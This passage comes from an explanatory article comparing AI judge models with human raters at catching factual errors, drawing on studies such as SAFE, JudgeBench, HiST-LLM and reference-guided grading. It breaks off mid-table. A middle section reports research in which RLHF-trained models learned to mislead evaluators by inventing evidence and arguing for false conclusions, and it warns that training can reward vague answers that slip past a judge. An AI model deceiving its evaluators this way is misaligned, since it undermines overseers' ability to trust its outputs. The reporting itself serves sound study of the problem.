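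The gap between the two prompts is larger. The plain prompt asks only which text is better. The detailed one, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, also has the model write its own answer before judging. That change alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 points, from clearly below the human range to slightly above it.

All of these verdicts are preferences, so a wrong one doesn't prove that the rater overlooked the error.

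### How the fact-checker works

The system first has a language model decide whether a web search is likely to help. The model notes whether the text contains facts that a search could check, and whether it is really a math solution or a word count, which a search can't check. If fact-checking looks useful, the system takes each answer through the same steps. For the paragraph about the fall of Constantinople that gives the wrong year, they would go roughly like this:

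1. The model splits the answer into separate claims, such as "He had an enormous cannon" and "It fell in 1451."
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. The second becomes "Constantinople fell to the Ottomans in 1451."
3. It searches the web for the claim, up to three times by default.
4. It reads the results, writes a short justification and marks the claim true or false.
5. It looks at both answers together, with their lists of marked claims, and picks the better one.

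The procedure makes the year hard to overlook, even though it is only one detail in a long and mostly accurate paragraph. But in the last step the model still judges which text is better, so it could decide that one false claim matters less than ten true ones. The fourth step also relies entirely on the model's reading of the search results, so a historical mistake that many websites repeat could pass as true.

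When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the steps above, its accuracy did not improve notably on any of the four collections tested. With the detailed prompt, it often failed to follow the required output format, which made many of its verdicts unusable.

Tools for other subjects had mixed results. On hard programming problems, running the code raised accuracy from 38% to 72% with the detailed prompt. On easy programming problems, where GPT-4o was already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. On a set of difficult math word problems, the detailed prompt without tools did better than the systems with tools, which reached only about 56%. On general chat and safety questions, tools lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the errors on these chat and safety questions and found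 that in 18 of them the judge was wrong with or without tools. In 9, including some of the same cases, the system had used an unsuitable tool. For example, it checked the facts in two replies to a dangerous request when it should have preferred the refusal.

Search can also correct a model's inflated grades for its own answers. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 graded its own short answers to factual questions and marked 81% correct. When it could consult search results, it marked 64% correct, close to the 63% it scored on a word-overlap comparison with reference answers.

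### SAFE and the first claim to beat human raters

The fact-checker is adapted from SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. SAFE grades the claims in a single answer instead of comparing two answers, and it sets aside claims irrelevant to the question. As The Decoder reports, the researchers compared SAFE's ratings of 16,011 facts with human ratings from an earlier dataset and found that they matched 72% of the time. They then examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*.

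These two figures are enough to estimate the smallest possible gap in accuracy, even though nobody checked the facts on which SAFE and the human raters agreed. On those facts, both were right or both were wrong, so they cannot affect the difference. SAFE was right on 76% of the remaining 28%, which means that the human raters were right on at most 24% of them:

0.28 × (0.76 − 0.24) ≈ 0.146

If the 100 cases were typical, SAFE was more accurate than the human raters by at least 14.6 percentage points. That is a much bigger lead than in LongFact pairwise. Models had made the errors naturally.

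However, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) points out that the human raters had to rely on preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the web through Google. Some apparent human errors may therefore have been due to missing information. The same paper tested SAFE again on 786 facts against three annotators with full internet access and found 84.48% agreement. A simpler checker, which ran one search per claim and read the top five results more carefully, agreed with the annotators more often. In one case, repetitive search snippets led SAFE to accept the false claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations.

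The original paper called SAFE's performance "superhuman". According to BTW Media's *Google's DeepMind unveils a superhuman AI system SAFE*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowdworker. His objection to the word seems right, but it matters less to a company that would otherwise use crowdworkers. SAFE was also more than 20 times cheaper than crowdworkers, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*.

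Checking claims one at a time creates a different problem when developers turn the results into a training reward. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that one such reward rose as a model added true statements barely related to the question. For every method that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained this filler. SAFE's relevance check guards against it, but Findeis and colleagues dropped that check from their version and left the judgment of which facts matter to the final comparison.

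### Newer models and stricter judges

GPT-4o is now an old model, and more recent judges have matched people closely when given the source. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) collected 11,943 claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had made while citing YouTube videos. Three judge models assessed whether each video supported the claim, using its transcript, title, description and upload date. All three agreed on 87.7% of claims.

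Two people also labeled about 100 claims each. The model judges agreed with one person on 80.4% to 90.2% of claims and with the other on 90.1% to 95.0%. The two people agreed with each other on 87.8% of 49 claims that both labeled, which is roughly how often the models agreed with them.

Yet the judges produced very different error counts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rejected between 12.2% and 18.7% of claims, depending on the subject, while Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast rejected between 3.7% and 6.5%. Most of GPT-5.2's rejections were for overstatement, meaning that the claim exaggerated the video's content. The human checks made this difference look smaller than it was, because Gemini 3 Flash had rejected half of the claims in each sample. In the full collection, it had accepted about 95% of claims, and accepted claims give a stricter judge the most opportunity to disagree.

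It isn't obvious which judge was more accurate, because people can reasonably disagree about how much exaggeration makes a claim unsupported. People have less reason to disagree about whether a date is wrong, which is one advantage of planting errors.

Other evidence suggests that recent models catch mistakes that careful people miss. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked news summaries for unsupported statements. Expert annotators had already labeled the same summaries. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 summaries on which the two models and the original labels did not all agree. In 44 of these, both models reported an error but the experts had not, and the reviewers sided with the models in 43. In another 40, both models accepted a summary that the experts had marked as flawed, and the reviewers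 sided with the models in 27.

The first result is striking, but the reviewers were not blinded. They saw the models' explanations and the exact words the models objected to, but only a label from the experts. Explanations can help reviewers find real errors, but can also lead them to accept doubtful ones.

### Why people miss errors

Checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a clumsy sentence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers for overall quality and another to mark specific types of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (an AC1 of 0.64) than about refusals (0.94).

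A confident tone made factual errors harder for crowdworkers to spot. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then compared the crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful annotations. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall and missed more in the assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the crowdworkers found more. The researchers both wrote the instructions and supplied the expert labels, so this is not a fully independent check, but a general difference in strictness would not explain why the two counts moved in opposite directions.

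Time limits make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators saw two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and earned twice as much for a correct verdict.

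Wen and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its answers hardly improved, but people believed them more often. With a reward model trained on judgments of similar questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and their overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance. With a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model had learned to pick out favorable evidence, invent evidence, and build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

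This matters for any comparison between people and judge models, because most chatbots have been trained this way. It also suggests that LongFact pairwise was fairly easy for its human annotators. Both answers in each pair came from the same model and had much the same tone, so the wrong one had no particular advantage from sounding more confident. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue explain the annotators' mistakes, but they did not test this.

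### Planted errors and natural ones

LongFact pairwise may also have made the judge models look more accurate than they are, because planted errors appear to be easier for models to detect than natural ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests for reward models and judge models. In its factuality section, a model has to find the one accurate answer among four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some of the wrong answers contain ordinary mistakes, while others come from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. When Malik and colleagues tried building the test in different ways, reward models had the most trouble with the version in which all the errors were natural.

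A likely reason is that natural errors were plausible enough for a language model to generate, and other models, which learned from much the same text, may also rate them as plausible. An error inserted by hand interrupts the model's own wording, so a judge that simply favors familiar-sounding text would tend to choose the untouched answer. Findeis and colleagues saw signs of this preference in their programming test, where judges without tools favored GPT-4's failed solutions over correct ones from another source. The same preference would have helped the judge in LongFact pairwise.

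Scores on the factuality section vary widely. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 found the accurate answer 82.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5%. Instructions matter here as much as they did for GPT-4o. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived a reusable set of judging instructions from 100 examples and tested it on other questions. These instructions raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 69.1% to 84.4%, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B's from 52.2% to 64.3%. Having DeepSeek-V4-Flash write new criteria for each question lowered its accuracy to 65.0%.

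These scores can't show whether models are more accurate than people, because models also supplied the gold labels. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then chose the most accurate answer in each set of four. Malik and colleagues discarded about 30% of the questions because the two models disagreed, and spot-checked some of the rest. A mistake that both models made could therefore become a gold label, and a person who chose the correct answer would be marked wrong.

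In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) compared the verdicts of 114 models and flagged a label as suspect whenever stronger models were less likely to agree with it than weaker ones. By this test, about 10% of the questions in the factuality section are probably mislabeled. The method can't catch a mistake that the strongest models share, and it may flag a correct label when they are all wrong. It is therefore better for choosing labels to review than for correcting them.

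Planting errors doesn't guarantee good labels either. Land and Bikel also examined RM-Bench, whose chat questions pair a GPT-4o answer with a version in which a model has inserted factual errors. They flagged 32% of the labels in the hardest group, where the correct answer is short and the flawed one is long and detailed. As with the two answers about Constantinople, the label is probably right about which answer is more accurate, but a judge that has to pick the better answer may penalize the correct one for its brevity more than the flawed one for its errors.

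The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. It had the highest overall score in the original RewardBench 2 results and scored 84.6% on factuality. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have trained on overlapping data or that its developers may have tuned it to such benchmarks, but they could not inspect its training data.

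### Have models beaten people?

A search-assisted model can probably match non-experts at the narrow task of spotting wrong names, numbers and dates. SAFE's results and LongFact pairwise both support this, and both used models much weaker than today's. But in SAFE, the model had better access to information than the people did. A fairer experiment would test both people and models with and without a search engine, to separate skill at judging from access to the facts.

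Most factual problems in real answers are also less clear-cut than a planted wrong date. In the claims that Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello checked against videos, direct contradictions made up 4% to 19% of the problems, depending on the judge and the subject. Far more often, the claim exaggerated or added a precise detail that the source didn't contain. An added detail may still be true, so not all of these were necessarily factual errors. But a rater who is good at catching a tower described with too many stories may still miss an overconfident summary.

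Matching experts is harder than matching crowdworkers. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims, which professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models struggled to reproduce those ratings, though carefully chosen evidence helped. The scale is part of the difficulty, because two competent fact-checkers could disagree about whether a misleading claim is half true or mostly false. Historical questions that go beyond names and dates raise the same problem, and historians are the natural experts to compare models with.

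## Can a model judge a question it cannot answer?

Most AI labels come from a judge model with no expert or source to consult, so its accuracy on factual questions depends on what it learned in training. On questions it can't answer correctly, the judge usually does somewhat better than chance, but sometimes no better. Giving it a correct reference answer closes most of the gap between these questions and those it can answer, but introduces other errors.

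### Recognizing an answer and knowing it

A model may be able to judge a question it cannot answer, because judging may be easier than answering. Someone who can't recall when Constantinople fell may still recognize 1453 on seeing it. Or they may know that Mehmed II became sultan in 1451 and needed time to have his enormous cannon cast, which makes 1451 look too early for the fall. A judge also has to choose between only two answers, while someone answering has to choose from all possible years.

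The opposing argument is that a model that doesn't know the answer can judge only by style and plausibility. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compares such a judge to a student who grades an exam without an answer key after failing to answer the question themselves. The judge may choose an answer because it is longer, more confident or more detailed.

The disagreement is about one quantity. If a judge could answer a share k of the questions itself, then

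accuracy = k × a + (1 − k) × g

where a is its accuracy on the questions it could answer and g is its accuracy on the rest. If judging is much easier than answering, g should be well above 50%. If the judge has only style to go on, g should be near 50%, or lower when the wrong answers look better.

### Splitting the verdicts by what the judge knew

To test this, Krumdick and colleagues took 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, wrote 160 new ones about business and finance with experts' help, and had six models answer all 200. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 responses against a human-written reference answer. A response with any error counted as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 13% of responses without a clear verdict and paired correct responses with incorrect ones.

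Five of the six models then judged which response in each pair was more correct. Since these models had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate each judge's verdicts by whether its own answer had been right. These are the kappas between judges and analysts in the paper's 2026 version:

| Judge model | Could answer, no reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, own answer as reference | Could not answer, human reference |
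|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every pair contains one correct response, so if chance agreement is 50%, GPT-4o's kappa of 0.78 corresponds to about 89% accuracy and its kappa of 0.30 to about 65%. For Phi 4, g was about 46%, no better than chance. Seeing the candidate answers helped the stronger judges, but much less than the hopeful argument would suggest.

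This gap is easy to miss in an overall score. A judge that could answer 70% of the questions, and that matched GPT-4o's accuracy of 89% on questions it could answer and 65% on those it could not, would score 0.7 × 89 + 0.3 × 65, or about 82%.

GPT-4o was worse at judging the questions it had failed mainly because it lacked the answers, rather than because those questions are inherently harder to judge. With a human-written reference, its kappa on them rose to 0.83, not far below the 0.92 it reached with a reference on questions it had answered correctly (last column of the table).

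Many of these questions involve calculations, which a judge can redo. But a judge can't derive a historical fact such as the year of a siege, so g may be lower for such facts unless the judge happens to recognize the right answer.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a similar result in law. Models failed the written task in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and another model's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. This is consistent with the argument that models can't reliably judge questions they can't answer, but the paper doesn't separate the results by question, so we can't tell whether missing knowledge caused the bad grades.

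### JudgeBench and the scores since

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) based *JudgeBench* on the pessimistic argument. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept only those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect GPT-4o answer, so both have much the same style. The largest group, 154 pairs, comes from college-level exam questions that test knowledge.

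Judges were given every pair in both orders, and a contradictory verdict counted as wrong. This makes the scores look worse than ordinary accuracy. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first. The best model in the paper was OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 80.9% overall and 100% on coding, but 67.5% on knowledge. Going from the lowest setting to the highest raised its overall score by about 10 points and its knowledge score by less than 5. Longer reasoning can help a judge find a bug in a program, but it helps much less when the judge never learned the relevant fact.

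Tan and colleagues also had four models answer the questions themselves, and compared those scores (in percent) with their scores as judges:

| Model | Knowledge: answering | Knowledge: judging | Math: answering | Math: judging | Coding: answering | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 50.7 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
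| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 49.4 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

They concluded that the ability to judge an answer is highly correlated with the ability to produce one. Judging scores were higher in math and lower in coding, so neither argument holds for every subject. On knowledge questions the two scores were mostly close, which is a weak result for the judges because guessing helps them more. The exam questions have up to ten options, so a model that guesses will rarely answer correctly, but a judge that guesses consistently will be right half the time.

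Scores have risen a lot since. *JudgeProfile* reports 93.5% for Kimi-K3 and 90.9% for the much smaller Qwen 3.6-27B on a held-out quarter of its JudgeBench pairs, and Norman and colleagues reported 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. Modern judges can handle these questions, but they presumably also know far more of the answers, so the scores don't show that a model can judge a question it can't answer.

The mistakes in the pairs also come from a 2024 model. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the test from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. A 2026 judge may similarly struggle with a 2026 model's mistakes, particularly its own.

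### From knowing to comparing

A reference answer makes the judge's job easier. If the reference dates the fall of Constantinople to 29 May 1453, the judge can mark 1451 as wrong by comparing the two dates, without knowing anything about the Ottomans.

Even older models could grade short answers well when they had a reference. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had three models and three graduate students mark answers as true or false against a reference. When Llama 3.1 70B graded GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions, it reached a kappa of 0.93 with the students' majority. Agreement was lower on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where the better kappas included 0.74 and 0.78. The students also agreed with each other less often on TruthfulQA. All three gave the same mark to 82% to 86% of those answers, compared with 93% to 99% of the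 trivia answers. A question about a date is more like the trivia questions, while a question about why a city fell is probably more like TruthfulQA.

Whether the reference is right matters much more than who wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers, once people had checked them, worked almost as well as human-written ones. Unchecked answers are risky. Of the 40 model-written references that came with their MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave a triangle's area as 0 when it was 3.

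The table of kappas shows the same problem. When judges used their own answers as references on questions they had failed, all five did no better than with no reference. When the researchers deliberately supplied wrong references, judges rejected many correct responses. Unrelated references did not have this effect, so a nearly correct reference can mislead a judge more than an irrelevant one.

Sometimes a judge overruled a reference that was wrong, but a judge may also ignore a correct reference when its own answer is wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how often judges ignore the reference. They replaced correct references with other names or terms, wrote candidate answers to match each version, and told 13 judge models to grade by the reference they had. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading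 by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that plainly matched the reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

Newer judges may be much better at following a reference, but this also makes them more dependent on its accuracy. If the reference dates the fall of Constantinople to 1451, a judge that follows references as closely as GPT-5 does will mark the correct date, 1453, wrong nearly every time.

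### Correct answers that the reference omits

A reference can also be right but incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, collected answers to open-ended factual questions and had people look up the facts without seeing the references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers the original dataset marked incorrect were factually correct. Some references were incomplete, and others were out of date.

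Judges that had only the references repeated these mistakes. One that marked answers as simply correct or incorrect rejected about 20% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. Judges with no reference tend to have the opposite problem. In experiments by Krumdick and colleagues, judges without a human-written reference accepted more wrong answers and were especially lenient toward their own answers.

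Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm to reduce both errors. It accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless the answer also contains a false statement about what the question asks. If nothing matches, it consults a short note that a model compiles from Wikipedia. The model works from the question alone, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence the search. If the note is inconclusive, FactForm relies on the judge's own knowledge.

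On a scale from 0 to 1, correct answers lost an average of 0.198 points with the simple judge and 0.082 with FactForm. Wrong answers gained 0.027 with the simple judge and 0.073 with FactForm. The extra evidence helped the judge recognize many correct answers but also led it to accept more wrong ones, so the better choice depends on how the labels will be used.

### Two kinds of error in fire-safety law

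Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, offer a clear example of how a judge with a reference goes wrong. They gave models real questions about South Korean fire-safety rules, which the National Fire Agency had already answered. GPT-4o then graded answers against the agency's. Two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's own answers by hand, with the official answers and the relevant law in front of them, and compared the results:

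| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers (61.2% + 27.1%), a kappa of about 0.74. Nearly all of its errors were rejections of answers that people accepted. People accepted 72% of the answers, and the judge rejected 15% of those (10.8 / 72). Of the 28% that people rejected, it accepted about 3% (0.9 / 28). This is close to what Feng and colleagues found for their simple judge, although the subject and the judge model were different.

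Most of the wrongly rejected answers gave more detail than a short official answer. One question was whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could go without fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp probably fell under an exemption for places with outside airflow, and advised asking the local fire station. The model listed that exemption along with several others, such as bathrooms and places with corrosive gas. The judge rejected this answer, which people had accepted. The rejection was arguably reasonable, because most of the listed exemptions had nothing to do with the ramp.

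The wrongly accepted answers tended to be vague. Asked when to inspect a military building with no recorded approval date, the model suggested contacting the fire authorities, while the official answer named the Ministry of National Defense. The paper's commentary defends the model's answer, so the human label is also disputable.

Judges with references can also err on the lenient side. In *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used a Portuguese-language model, Sabiá-4, to grade answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, including history questions. The model broke each official answer into separate points, then checked which of them a response had made. It agreed with two human reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of 200 checks, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. Its most common error was to credit a point that the reviewer considered missing. It may have been lenient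 rather than strict because a checklist doesn't penalize extra detail, but the checks covered only 11 exam items.

### What these errors do to training data

Suppose a developer uses the fire-safety judge to grade 1,000 answers and trains a model on the ones it accepts. The judge accepts 621 answers, of which only 9 are wrong, but it also rejects 108 correct ones. Those 108 are disproportionately detailed, so the new model learns to write short replies like the agency's.

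If the developer instead makes preference labels by pairing accepted answers with rejected ones at random, they get four kinds of pair:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 70.5% |
| Correct | Correct | 28.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.0% |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.4% |

Very few labels rank a false answer above a true one. The bigger problem is the 28% that rank one correct answer above another, because training on them makes the reward model give higher scores to answers that resemble the reference. This bias is consistent, so collecting more labels won't remove it.

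Wrongly rejected answers can also make a system too cautious. Feng and colleagues used labels from exact word matching to choose rules for when a model is confident enough to answer. In their pilot, this matching missed 42% of correct answers. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules withheld 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than the model's own stated confidence did, but only 7.8 more wrong ones. The rules' overall disadvantage was much smaller on new questions and could have been due to chance.

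Wrongly accepted answers are rare in the fire-safety data, but training can make them more common. Rewarding a model for vague answers can train it to write more of them. Wen and colleagues saw this effect with human evaluators, who accepted far more wrong answers after the model had been trained on human feedback. The 3% acceptance rate comes from answers written without any training to get past this judge, so it may rise with such training.

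### What this predicts for obscure facts

The fall of Constantinople is easy to check. Suppose the question is instead how many men a minor Genoese captain brought to defend the city, and the only record is an unpublished letter. Neither the judge model nor the human rater has seen the letter, and a web search finds nothing. FactForm would then rely on the judge's own knowledge, which the reference and the search were meant to replace.

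A reference taken from the letter would solve the problem if it were correct. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that judges were more likely to go against a false reference when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. The study varied the fame of the inserted name, not the obscurity of the question, but the likely explanation is that judges have weaker beliefs about things they have seldom read about. If so, a judge would readily follow a correct reference about the captain, but would also be unlikely to notice a copying error in it.

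Without a reference answer, a preference for detail shared by a person and a judge model could decide most of their labels. Suppose each independently chooses the more detailed answer in 80% of pairs, and detail is unrelated to accuracy. They will agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), a normal rate for human and AI labels, but each will be right on only 50%. If the wrong answer is the more detailed one in 60% of pairs, as might happen when models invent details, each will be right on only 44%, and they will still agree on 68%.

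## How reliable are AI judgements of historical fact?

Judge models are much less accurate on specialist history than their exam scores suggest, and they do best when given a source that contains the answer. They can then find plain facts, such as who held which post and when, more thoroughly than trained people. They are less reliable on long documents, obscure places and events that governments have tried to cover up.

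### What models know without a source

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) measures how much models know about some 600 past societies. It uses 36,000 facts from Seshat, a databank that researchers have been compiling with historians and archaeologists since 2011. A typical question asks whether a society had writing at a certain time. The model chooses from "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent", where "inferred" means that scholars have only indirect evidence.

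The best of seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46.0% in August 2024, while guessing would score 25%. These figures are balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy across the four possible answers, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the most common one. When the only options were "present" and "absent", GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.2%, while guessing would score 50%.

If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then for GPT-4 Turbo

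46.0 = 100k + 25(1 − k)

which gives a k of 28%. The same calculation for GPT-4o with two options gives 26%, so the models' main difficulty wasn't telling direct evidence from inference. A judge that knew 28% of the facts and tossed a coin for the rest would pick the accurate answer in 64% of pairs.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.8% on high-school world history in MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exams. However, Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five tests of historical ability and found that scores fell sharply when the test material was no longer in the training data, when the subject was global instead of Western history, and when models had to write answers instead of choosing them. A harder test often changes more than one of these things, so it is difficult to say how much each contributes. Hutchinson also concludes that historical reasoning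 was beyond the leading models, but he submitted the paper in November 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

In the HiST-LLM results, GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on Latin America and early history than on Europe and recent history, which one might expect models to know best. It scored 49.2% on Latin America, 44.4% on Europe, 42.6% on Sub-Saharan Africa and 38.0% on Oceania. It scored 55.3% on the period from 8000 to 6000 BCE and only 38.7% on the period from 1500 to 2000 CE. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models handle the little that scholars know about early societies well and do worse with the complexity of later ones. Questions about early periods may also be easier to reason out, since a model can guess without specialist knowledge that a Neolithic village had no law courts.

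Hauser and colleagues did not test any experts, so their statement that the models fall short of experts is not based on a direct comparison. A specialist on Rome might also do badly on questions about Oceania. The gold labels are somewhat uncertain too, because experts had reviewed only 14,000 of the 36,000 facts. Graduate research assistants had coded the rest, and the team expects expert review to change fewer than 5% of those.

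### Historians with and without their books

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, did test historians. Their 400 questions concern the examinations that selected Chinese officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote each question and listed the points a good answer should make, 27 on average. One question is about the *zhujuan*, or "vermilion scripts". An answer earns points for explaining that clerks recopied each candidate's paper in red ink, and for adding that this kept examiners from favoring people they knew. It loses five points for inventing a source and three for converting a Chinese date wrongly. The final score is the points earned, minus penalties, as a percentage of the points available.

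About 20 history professors and doctoral students provided two sets of human scores, one from memory and one with reference works:

| | Explaining terms | Facts | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historians with books | 74.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 60.7 |
| Historians without books | 35.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.6 | 39.6 | 27.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.2 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
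| GPT-5.2 | 6.4 | 21.9 | 16.2 | 14.8 |

The two best models did slightly better overall than historians working from memory, and much better on facts. With books, the historians doubled their average score and beat every model on all three tasks. Gao and colleagues describe the models as competitive on reasoning and far behind on terms and facts, but their figures don't quite support this, because historians with books led the best model by 37 points on terms, 22 on reasoning and 12 on facts.

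A low score here mostly means that an answer left things out. Gemini 3 Pro made only about a quarter of the factual points on the historians' lists, but it seldom triggered a penalty. That is somewhat reassuring for preference labels, since a judge doesn't have to produce 27 points from memory. However, DeepSeek-R1, one of the 18 models tested, did the scoring, and it may have missed errors that a historian would have noticed. Gao and colleagues chose it from six candidates because its scores on 50 answers correlated best with historians' scores, at 0.77, where 1 is perfect.

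The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) notes that researchers had not systematically tested reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, on historical tasks. The results from Gao and colleagues fill part of this gap and suggest that reasoning helps only a little, as it did on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's average from 11.1 to 14.1 and left DeepSeek-V3.2's almost unchanged, at 18.7.

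### What a source adds

Historians' scores doubled when they could consult books, but giving the models passages from Chinese Wikipedia didn't consistently help. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 27.4 with ten documents and 25.5 with a hundred. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the lack of good material on the subject in such collections and to irrelevant passages distracting the models. The historians probably benefited as much from knowing which books to consult as from having access to them.

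When the text contains the answer, models can be more thorough than people. In *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an existing database of Chinese officials' careers, which trained research assistants had compiled mostly from the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. They gave three models the encyclopedia entries for 197 of these officials and asked for every post, with the organization, title and dates. An AI judge checking a biography against a source would have to do much the same thing, finding the relevant line and comparing it.

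To decide which posts were real, Zhu and colleagues pooled everything the assistants and models had recorded. A judge model then checked each claim against Baidu Baike and other authoritative Chinese sources. Two research assistants audited 500 of the claims, with 94% agreement.

The leading models recovered 10 to 16 percentage points more of the verified events than the assistants had. For an official with 20 posts, that is two or three more posts. The share of recorded events that were true changed only modestly, so the models weren't simply listing more guesses. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the assistants' fatigue, time pressure and selective reading, especially for officials with long and overlapping careers. They also estimate that a model costs $0.13 per official and a human coder $6.25.

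The size of the advantage is less certain than the cost. A judge model decided which claims were true, so any mistake it shared with the tested models would count in those models' favor. The assistants had also built the database earlier, so anything Baidu Baike's editors added later would look like something the assistants had missed. But it isn't surprising that people miss things in this kind of work. Zhu and colleagues cite a database of cabinet ministers whose human coders reached a reliability of about 0.80, and below 0.70 for some variables.

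Sources helped much less in a study of French parliamentary history. For *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic*, Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026) generated questions from the 1887 debates and two newspapers, the monarchist *Le Gaulois* and the left-wing *L'Intransigeant*. One question was how the press criticized the creation of university chairs, and how this criticism differed from the education minister's arguments in parliament. A language model answered the questions using documents that a search system had found, and a historian graded 50 of the answers.

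A judge model marked the same 50 answers under two conditions. In one it had the original documents, and in the other it had a short reference answer that a model had written along with the question:

| | Judge with documents | Judge with reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers it accepted | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
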